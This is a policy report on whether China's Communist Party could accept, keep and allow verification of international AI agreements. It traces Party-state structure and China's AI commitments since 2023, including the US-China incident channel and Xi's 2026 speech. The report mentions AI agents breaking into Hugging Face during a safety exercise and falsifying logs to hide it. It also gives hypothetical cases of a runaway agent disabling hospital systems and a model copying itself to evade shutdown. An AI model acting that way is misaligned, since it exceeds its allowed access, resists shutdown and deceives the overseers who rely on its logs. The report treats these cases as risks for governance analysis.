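# Can the Chinese Communist Party be a constructive participant in international AI agreements?

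## Who would be signing, and what they would be asked to accept

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has governed China since 1949 and has about 100 million members. Chinese and American companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems, so an international agreement on advanced AI would do little without China, and China's consent would in practice be the Party's consent. The Chinese and American governments have already reached a limited agreement. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that in September 2026 they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Scholars and officials disagree about whether the Party would accept anything more demanding, keep it, and let outsiders check. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use the same terms differently. "China signed" can refer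 to very different Chinese bodies, and "an AI agreement" can mean anything from a telephone line to a limit on the size of AI models.

### How the Party directs the state

China has two parallel hierarchies, the state and the Party. The state has a president, a premier, a cabinet (the State Council), ministries and a legislature. The Party has its own committees at every level, which outrank the state bodies at the same level. A minister formally answers to the premier, but each ministry contains a leading Party group, and the Party's personnel department controls senior appointments. The constitution describes the Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism.

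The Party's top leader is its general secretary, Xi Jinping, who has held the post since 2012. He is also state president, the title under which foreign leaders usually meet him, but his power comes from the Party post and from his chairmanship of the Central Military Commission. The Politburo Standing Committee, a group of seven since 2012, makes the biggest decisions with him. Outsiders mostly have to guess how far the other six members can restrain him.

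Below that level, the Party's central commissions, including those for foreign affairs, cyberspace, and science and technology, each set policy for a whole field and make the ministries follow it. China's main regulator of AI services, the Cyberspace Administration of China, writes many of the country's rules for those services. It is also the office of the cyberspace commission under a second name, so foreign officials who meet the regulator are meeting a Party body.

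Foreign negotiators mostly deal with two ministries. Foreign Affairs handles treaties and the United Nations, while Commerce handles trade and export controls. In 2026 the AI talks with Washington went through the trade channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesman placed the first AI dialogue under the existing "economic and trade consultation mechanism". He Lifeng also sits on the Politburo, a body of about two dozen people that includes the Standing Committee. An American counterpart can probably judge his authority better from that seat than from his state title.

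The People's Liberation Army is separate from all of this. It is the Party's army and takes orders from the Party's Central Military Commission. (A state commission of the same name has the same members.) The defence ministry conducts diplomacy and does not command troops. Chinese and American officers meet separately to discuss encounters at sea and in the air, and crisis communication. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes two such meetings in November 2026.

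Under this structure, the State Council can conclude a treaty and the legislature's standing committee can ratify it, but neither would overrule the Party leadership, and no Chinese court could hold that leadership to the text. A promise from the Commerce Ministry does not bind the army unless Xi, as chairman of the military commission, orders the army to comply. But once the leadership has adopted an obligation as its own policy, it can quickly direct regulators, companies and generals to follow it. A Chinese signature therefore needs to be backed by a decision at the top and by instructions to the organs that would have to change their behaviour. Outsiders rarely see the decision itself, but they can see signs of it, such as new domestic rules or a public endorsement from Xi.

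### What "constructive" means

In this report, a constructive participant is a state that accepts obligations that require it to give up something it wants, keeps them, and lets others check. A promise to give up something a government never wanted is very little evidence of how it would treat a promise that required a real sacrifice. Keeping the obligations is compliance, and it counts whether the motive is fear, self-interest or principle, because all three produce the same behaviour. Letting others check means accepting verification, the processes and tools that give one participant evidence on whether another is keeping the rules.

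None of these tests requires friendliness, trust or shared values. Imagine a dictatorship called Arvia that jails its critics and insults its neighbours. It signs a ceiling on missiles, scraps a third of its force to comply, and stays under the limit for ten years because its generals fear an arms race they would lose. But it turns away every inspector. Arvia passes two of the tests, because it has made a real sacrifice and kept the rule, but it fails the test of accepting checks. Its neighbours cannot tell whether it is complying and will arm themselves in case it is not, which undoes much of the benefit of its restraint. If Arvia's leaders became friendly and held free elections, the neighbours might feel safer, but they still would not know how many missiles Arvia had.

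The same tests apply to the United States, and to any other signatory.

### What there is to regulate

A developer produces an AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Engineers measure the processing power this takes, called compute, in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips never sustain full speed. Compute attracts negotiators because it is physical. Inspectors can count chips and meter electricity, but they have no comparable way to track an idea for a better algorithm.

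A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access, so they can monitor users or withdraw the model. Others, including many Chinese companies, publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall the copies.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human direction and people cannot readily stop them. A milder version has already occurred. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise in 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. People stopped those agents, but the worry is about more capable ones, and about what a rival government would conclude if such agents attacked its power grid.

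### Four kinds of agreement

The least demanding kind of agreement is incident notification, a promise to tell the other government when something has gone badly wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules obliging major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on the threshold for passing a report on. He thought the likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. They would also have to decide "who sits at each end", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is awkward for China, because an official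 from a civilian ministry could pass on a report about a company's runaway agent but could hardly give assurances about an intrusion that looked like the army's work. Notifying the other side would be embarrassing and would disclose some of what a country's AI systems can do, but these drawbacks are bearable.

A promise of human control over weapons is a larger commitment, because a military loses some speed when a person has to approve what a machine could do alone. How much it loses depends on the wording. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced such an understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026, and he described it in two ways in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version, humans take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" begins without a human.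 A drone that picks its own target would violate the broad version but might be allowed under the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the promise would work. In China, the army would have to carry out the promise, but Bessent's usual counterpart is a vice-premier responsible for trade.

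Shared testing comes next. In its least demanding form, governments compare methods. Bessent said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its most demanding form, governments agree on red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that no participant may allow in any model, or in any model it releases.

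A test that two allies ran together suggests how much would depend on the wording of a red line. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished six or seven times in ten. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within days. A red line against publishing the weights of any model that can complete the attack would have forbidden this, while one limited to models that complete it reliably would have allowed it. If the rule covered every kind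 of release, the American companies would have been the first to break it.

Limits on training runs are the most demanding of the four. Governments would set a ceiling in FLOP, or forbid runs above some size until certain safety conditions hold, and companies would give up the training that produces frontier models. Which companies this affects depends on where the ceiling is set. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the training compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model of April 2026, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4, two American models of 2025, are 6.6 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁶, though it marks both as speculative. If these estimates are roughly right, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would have blocked both American runs and allowed the Chinese one. Beijing's signature on that ceiling would therefore be weak evidence on the cost test, at least until Chinese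 companies had the chips to exceed it. Nobody is close to negotiating such a limit. Chan called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times.

### How far China trails

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models somewhere between four and eight months behind the best American ones, but they measure different things.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had lagged the best private ones by four months on average since January. It used an index that combines many tests, and it counted an open model as having caught up if the older private model was not significantly better. When Epoch required a higher score, the lag grew to six months. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, but it is a rough proxy for the gap between China and America because so many of the strongest open models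 are Chinese. Epoch thinks the figure may be too small, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies sometimes hold back their best systems. When Epoch compared the two countries directly, it found that Chinese models had lagged American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

The British figure covers only hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months on cyber for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing may have stopped.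 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering.

Some assessments are much more favourable to China. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026), though a small percentage lead can represent several months of work. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding, the visible part of websites. A week later, the same model stalled halfway through the simulated attack, and for an agreement about dangerous capabilities, hacking results deserve more weight than front-end coding results.

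These figures don't cover unreleased models or how many chips China will have for its next training runs. It is also unclear whether the gap makes cooperation more or less likely. Chan argued in The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, argued that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

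## What Beijing has agreed to on AI since 2023

Beijing has endorsed a fair number of AI texts since 2023, but almost none of them would require a Chinese company, ministry or army unit to change what it does. Other governments have rarely asked for more. The record is still useful because it shows whether Beijing signed something more specific at the several points when it could have.

Commitments of this kind come in three strengths. In a statement, governments describe a risk they see or an aim they share. In a political understanding, they say they will do or refrain from doing a particular thing, without accepting a legal duty. A binding obligation is a duty accepted under international law, usually by ratifying a treaty. Legal form does not determine how much a commitment demands, since a treaty can be trivial and a political understanding can lead an army to scrap weapons. But a government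 can abandon a political understanding without breaking the law, and others may not be able to tell whether it has abandoned a statement.

| Date | Step | Beijing's choice | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Endorsed | Statement |
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Endorsed | Statement |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks with the US | Attended | Talks, no joint text |
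| Sept 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | Did not endorse | None |
| Nov 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Agreed with the US | Political understanding |
| Feb 2026 | Military AI text, A Coruña | Did not endorse | None |
| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded it | Probably binding, with no known limits on AI |
| Sept 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed with the US | Political understanding |
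| Nov 2026 | Humans in military decisions | Agreed, according to the US | Unconfirmed political understanding |

### Summit statements

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China, over the objections of some British politicians. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. They resolved to study the risks together and to keep meeting, but did not commit to any tests, limits or reports.

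On the second day a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies to test new models before release. China was not among them, but Britain had chosen the group from what it called like-minded countries, so China's absence is weak evidence of what Beijing would have accepted. The follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 is better evidence. China took part in the ministers' session there but did not sign the statement in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe AI risks.

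Beijing has been more willing to endorse texts about access and development. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and each government supported the other's. At the Paris summit of February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. None of this shows much about how Beijing would treat a burdensome obligation. The Bletchley text does give negotiators agreed language, since a Chinese official cannot easily dismiss loss of control as a Western fantasy when his government has endorsed a document that describes it.

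### Weapons

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI. At The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a call to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. It contained no request to give up any weapon. In Seoul in September 2024, the hosts offered a longer "blueprint for action", which was also not binding but went into more detail on risk assessments and on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it, including the United States. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

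Beijing's record only partly fits a pattern of signing vague texts and declining to sign specific ones. Both Seoul meetings fit that pattern. But Washington also declined to sign one summit later, and Beijing accepted one of the blueprint's most specific points within ten weeks, in a meeting with the American president.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. It is a well-made political understanding because it concerns one identifiable decision and each government can quote the other's text back to it. It also required neither government to give up much, since no nuclear-armed state had announced any wish to let a machine decide on a launch. The understanding does not cover AI that interprets radar warnings or recommends targets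 to the person who decides, and neither government offered the other a way to verify compliance.

At the United Nations, China has taken a position that sounds more ambitious than America's. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for years in an expert group in Geneva that works by consensus. China told the group in 2018 that it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, whereas successive American governments have opposed any new treaty. The difficulty lies in what China means by such a weapon. Its papers of 2018 and 2022 list five characteristics:

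- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without any human intervention or control through the whole of its task.
- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills or maims indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

Most outside analysts read the list as cumulative, so that a weapon must have all five to fall under the ban. On that reading, China's ban would not cover a swarm of a hundred armed drones that searches an area and attacks whatever its software classifies as a tank. No human picks the targets, but the operators can recall the swarm, its software stays fixed during the mission, and its designers would claim that it can tell a tank from an ambulance. The ban would cover only weapons that a general could neither aim nor stop. No competent general would want such weapons, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate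 ones, so China would give up very little.

The 2022 paper can be read more generously, because it also has a category of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which must stay under human control, allow humans to suspend them at any time, and comply with the laws of war. Many other governments favour a similar division between weapons to ban and weapons to regulate. If China agreed to binding rules for the weapons to be regulated, with a strict definition of human control, its army would have to change how it designs and uses drones. China has not proposed such rules in any detail, and in December 2023 it abstained when 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution that did little more than ask the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. I consider China's position a statement about a treaty, with very little in it about the weapons armies are actually buying.

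### From Geneva to the trade talks

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's technology industry. The delegations issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement, and the governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

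The subject came up again at Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). By July, the planned agenda included the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property (Asia Times, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted the talks because it feared it was losing the AI race.

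In September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, Chinese and US officials then held what the Commerce Ministry called the first AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). This must mean the first within the trade talks, since the Geneva talks came earlier. The ministry listed tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council among the topics on which the two sides exchanged views, but it gave AI only one sentence and did not report what anyone said about it.

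Putting AI in the trade talks helps because the negotiators can reach their leaders and, unlike the Geneva delegations, meet often. But it also exposes the AI talks to disputes over soybeans and tariffs. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if it collapses, the AI dialogue could easily end too. Guo later referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, so Beijing may intend to separate the AI talks from the trade talks. It has not said which ministry would run them.

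### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments each published their own list of results and did not issue a joint statement on AI. The AI passages in the two lists are so similar that officials evidently negotiated the wording.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight points. The two sides "agree on the establishment of" an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, compares this with the American text. In the White House version, the two countries have already "established" the dialogue, the next exchange will take place "by November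 2026", and AI is called "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for it.

The only public disagreement was over the name. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing kept writing "AI", and its foreign ministry would say only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name itself is trivial, but the episode is a warning that Beijing may not confirm other agreements that Washington announces.

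Foreign Minister Wang Yi, in turn, announced that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This promise is broader than exchanging views, and even his own ministry's eight points omit it. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, had already noticed the two governments emphasizing different things after the May summit, when Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". It helps both leaders at home, but it also leaves each government free to decide later what it promised.

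The texts record a political understanding between the two governments to talk about risks and set up an incident channel. Talking about risks requires almost nothing of either government. The incident channel could require a little more, and outsiders can see whether officials have set it up, which isn't true of most of the earlier commitments. On 10 November, seven weeks after the summit, Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times.

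The Chinese list ends with a separate paragraph on the armed forces, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The paragraph does not connect the memorandum to AI. So there are two planned lines, one for AI incidents and one for military crises, and if an AI agent broke into a military network, the incident would seem to belong to both.

### What the incident channel still lacks

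Nobody has published a definition of an incident. When the agreement came out, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. One unclear case would be an American company's agent that, in the middle of a long task, gets into a Chengdu hospital's computers at night and shuts some of them down.

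The hospital would find out first. Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so the Cyberspace Administration would probably know by morning. It would see an intrusion from American servers and struggle to tell whether the cause was a runaway agent or an attack by American intelligence. The people who could explain what happened work for the American company, which may not have noticed yet. Even if it has, it may not have to report the incident quickly. California's law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and the reports go to the state government, which has no channel to Beijing. An American official could therefore have a working channel to Chinese counterparts but no information to give them.

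Chinese reporting rules require the operator of the damaged network to report an incident. If a Chinese developer's AI agent damages a network in Ohio, there may be no Chinese operator with anything to report. Triolo's domestic reporting rules would also have to give the developer a separate duty to report.

A threshold also has to distinguish between kinds of event. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can report an accident but will not report an attack it ordered, so for attacks the channel would mainly carry denials. A denial is useful only if the other side has a reason to believe it. According to The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other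 that no deliberate attack was under way after an AI agent had got into sensitive infrastructure. Logs from the developer might help, though the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified some logs.

Triolo suggested that dedicated technical staff answer the hotline, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI is an obvious American candidate, but China has no close equivalent. Its AI safety association, founded in 2025, is a network of universities and research institutes with no regulatory powers. The Cyberspace Administration has those powers but spends much of its time on censorship. Sisson thought that an incident involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, and that would require a route past the technical staff, planned in advance. Chinese officials have left older military hotlines unanswered in a crisis, so setting up a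 new one would not be enough to reassure US officials.

Triolo's last condition was confidentiality. A government that receives a report of an agent breaking through a certain kind of defence also learns that the defence can be broken. If either government used such reports to plan its own intrusions, the other would stop sending them.

None of these gaps is hard to fill by the standards of arms control. Within a few months, two governments could agree on a one-page list of reportable events and a duty officer on each side. This makes the channel a better test of both Beijing and Washington than its modest content suggests. Chris McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, agreement on the list and the duty officers will be slow.

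### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, beside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, and a fourth was due in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Afterwards the Americans described two new agreements on AI, but Beijing does not appear to have confirmed either.

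Bessent announced an understanding on humans in military decisions on CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a sentence of Xi's, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That sentence covers all AI and doesn't mention the military. Xi was also describing what the countries should do, whereas Bessent described a promise they had made.

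There are at least three explanations. Xi may have agreed privately but not wanted the promise published, perhaps because the army had not yet agreed. Bessent may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. Or a written text may still be coming. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship. I lean towards the second explanation, mostly because of what happened with "super intelligence" in September, but I would change my mind if the promise appeared in the action plan or in a statement from the Chinese defence ministry.

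In Lima in 2024, both governments published the same narrow promise about nuclear weapons, whereas in 2026 only one of them described a much wider promise, on television. If the wider promise were real, it could constrain the Chinese army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. He also warned that unless governments define which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Bessent's promise, as worded, would allow a human to approve every recommendation within two seconds, which would defeat its purpose.

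The other reported agreement is about "guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC on 19 November that both leaders thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails", and added that "we didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance aggregates other outlets' reporting, but a Reuters story in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), has the same substance. The best evidence is Trump's statement in the White House briefing room the next day, which described a plan and not just a shared opinion, though no text had appeared in between: "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". NPR's reporters, in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), could find no details of what the guardrails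 would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The points Reuters reported from it do not include AI.

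It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders did discuss AI there. But the published accounts do not mention a separate session of officials or technical experts, or the exchange on testing methods that he had expected. The two governments may have discussed AI only in the presidents' hour-long meeting, which also had to cover Taiwan, Iran, tariffs and farm exports. That would barely count as meeting the November deadline.

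### Who is refusing what

At the same APEC summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed watching. Xi was calling for coordination and human control. On their own, these remarks would suggest that Beijing wanted an agreement and Washington was the obstacle.

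Chinese diplomats present the matter roughly that way, and their account has some merit. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Since he has offered no burdensome limit, Beijing has had none to refuse. Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to rules written by many countries but would accept a few agreed with Xi, which would fit his phrase "the two of us". But a ceiling on training runs would control the technology no matter who wrote it, and his APEC remarks seem to rule that out.

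Xi's position commits him to less than it appears to, though. A leader can safely call for coordination when he expects the other side to decline, and Xi named no threshold, test or inspection that China would accept. Friction over technology also gave both sides reasons to hold back. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to AI chips. According to The Straits Times, Bessent used the same interview in which he announced the military understanding to describe America's technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The 2026 meetings show that Xi is willing to talk about risk, but they give almost no evidence about what he would sign if an American president proposed a demanding agreement.

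### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Beijing's most formal step on AI was an agreement, which did not involve Washington, to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization in July 2025. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that 29 countries signed the agreement with China a year later, just before the annual AI conference in Shanghai. (Asia Times put the number of China's new AI partners at 28.) The members include Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai.

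An agreement that creates an international organisation is normally a treaty, binding on the members that ratify it. If this one follows that pattern, it is the only binding AI commitment Beijing has made. But the duties in such treaties tend to concern budgets, votes and the legal status of staff. Chinese state media have described the organisation as an intergovernmental body for promoting global AI governance, and that description mentions no power to inspect laboratories, limit models or penalise members.

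George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, saw the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of allies that coordinates AI supply chains. On this view, the organisation's purpose is to gain influence. Xi used the Shanghai conference to offer developing countries training places and a Chinese weather-warning system, and governments that build their public services on Chinese AI will have reasons to support Chinese positions elsewhere. The organisation is also in some tension with Beijing's stated view that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A government fully committed to this view might have put its effort into a UN body, where it could not choose the founding members.

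The case for taking the organisation seriously as governance is first that most countries have no frontier developer and little say in the rules, although AI agents can break into their hospitals too. Poorer governments have asked for training and technical help, and regulators cannot enforce rules about a technology they don't understand. Pax Silica doesn't limit dangerous AI either. Countries also often gain influence by helping to build institutions of governance, as the United States did after the Second World War.

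Both sides of this dispute could agree on what would settle it. If the organisation adopts a safety standard that Chinese companies must meet before releasing a model, or requires members to report incidents to one another, China will have accepted a constraint in a body it leads. If in three years it has produced only training courses, declarations and contracts for Chinese suppliers, Chen's reading will look right. Either way, the organisation could not set a limit that covers every frontier developer, because no American developer is under its rules.

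## Whether China's leaders want limits on dangerous AI

Nobody has yet offered China a demanding limit on AI, so the agreements it has signed cannot show whether it would welcome one. The question here is whether China's leaders would prefer limits on all frontier developers, including their own, to no limits at all if every other government kept its word. Even a decision to sign or refuse such limits would not settle this, because a government might refuse limits it wants if it expects others to cheat, or accept limits it dislikes to save a trade deal.

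The hopeful argument starts from self-interest and does not assume that the Party is benevolent:

- China's leaders regard loss of control over AI as a real danger.
- The danger threatens the Party's own rule.
- China cannot remove the danger alone, because a foreign system could do the same damage.
- So the leaders have a reason to accept limits on Chinese developers in return for equal limits on foreign ones.

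China's leaders also want growth, and they want to catch up with the United States. The argument that they want limits on dangerous AI therefore holds only if they fear loss of control enough to give up some of both.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

The best evidence of what Xi himself thinks is his speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published in English as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that he gave his fullest earlier speeches on AI at Politburo study sessions, and that outsiders saw only summaries of them. Her comment appears in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the speech published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

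In the passage on security, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model behaving in ways its designers did not intend. Secondary risks (the Chinese word also means "derivative") come from how people use the technology or what it does to society, such as fraud or unemployment. A government worried only about misuse could focus on policing users, but flaws in the model are a reason to regulate developers. Arcesati took the phrase as a hint that Xi might be concerned about flaws in model design. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, was more struck by the phrase's prominence, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or bury it in a list.

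In his closing remarks, Xi said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and called for precise oversight and constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control". According to Arcesati, this is his first known use of the term "loss of control" about AI specifically, though in January he had used it about future technologies in general. So the idea has reached the top of the Party, which was not obvious two years ago. But Xi did not suggest that anyone slow down. Elsewhere in the speech, he said he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with "both speed and stability".

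Right after calling for AI to stay under human control, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He was almost certainly referring to American restrictions on chip exports, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. He might accept a ceiling on training runs that applied equally to every country, but accepting one while the United States kept withholding chips would contradict his objection. A Chinese official who disliked inspections could also use the phrase about "overstretching" national security against almost any proposal for them.

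### What "controllable" means

In the heading of the security passage, Xi said AI should be "secure and controllable". Chinese officials have used this phrase for more than a decade, and as Arcesati noted, "control" can mean political control, protection against hackers, or a preference for domestic technology. When Chinese regulators told banks to buy "secure and controllable" equipment in 2014, foreign suppliers understood that they were losing the business. A model that refused every question about the Tiananmen killings, ran on Huawei chips and kept intruders out would be controllable in all three senses, but it might still copy itself to another server when its operator tried to shut it down.

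The DigiChina contributors, writing separately, understood "control" differently. Arcesati doubted that Xi shared the worry of AI safety researchers abroad that a very capable system might not pursue the goals its designers intended. She pointed to an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech, whose wider idea of human control included preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took control to mean regulation, and predicted more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America wrote that smaller sessions at the conference applied Xi's call for security to AI agents. Participants asked who is liable for an agent's actions and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

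Lu came closest to the hopeful view. In her account, Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as they approached the frontier. She left open whether the change was "strategic or opportunistic". If Schaefer or Lu is right, American negotiators would have something concrete to discuss, namely what to test models for and what to do when one fails. A concept of control that covers human dignity and domestic chips would be much less useful to them.

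### MIRI's twelve quotations

Advocates of an agreement often cite *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (July 2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic and campaigns for an international halt to its development. Seven of the memo's twelve entries are official statements or texts that the Chinese government endorsed, and the other five come from scientists, scholars and their institutions.

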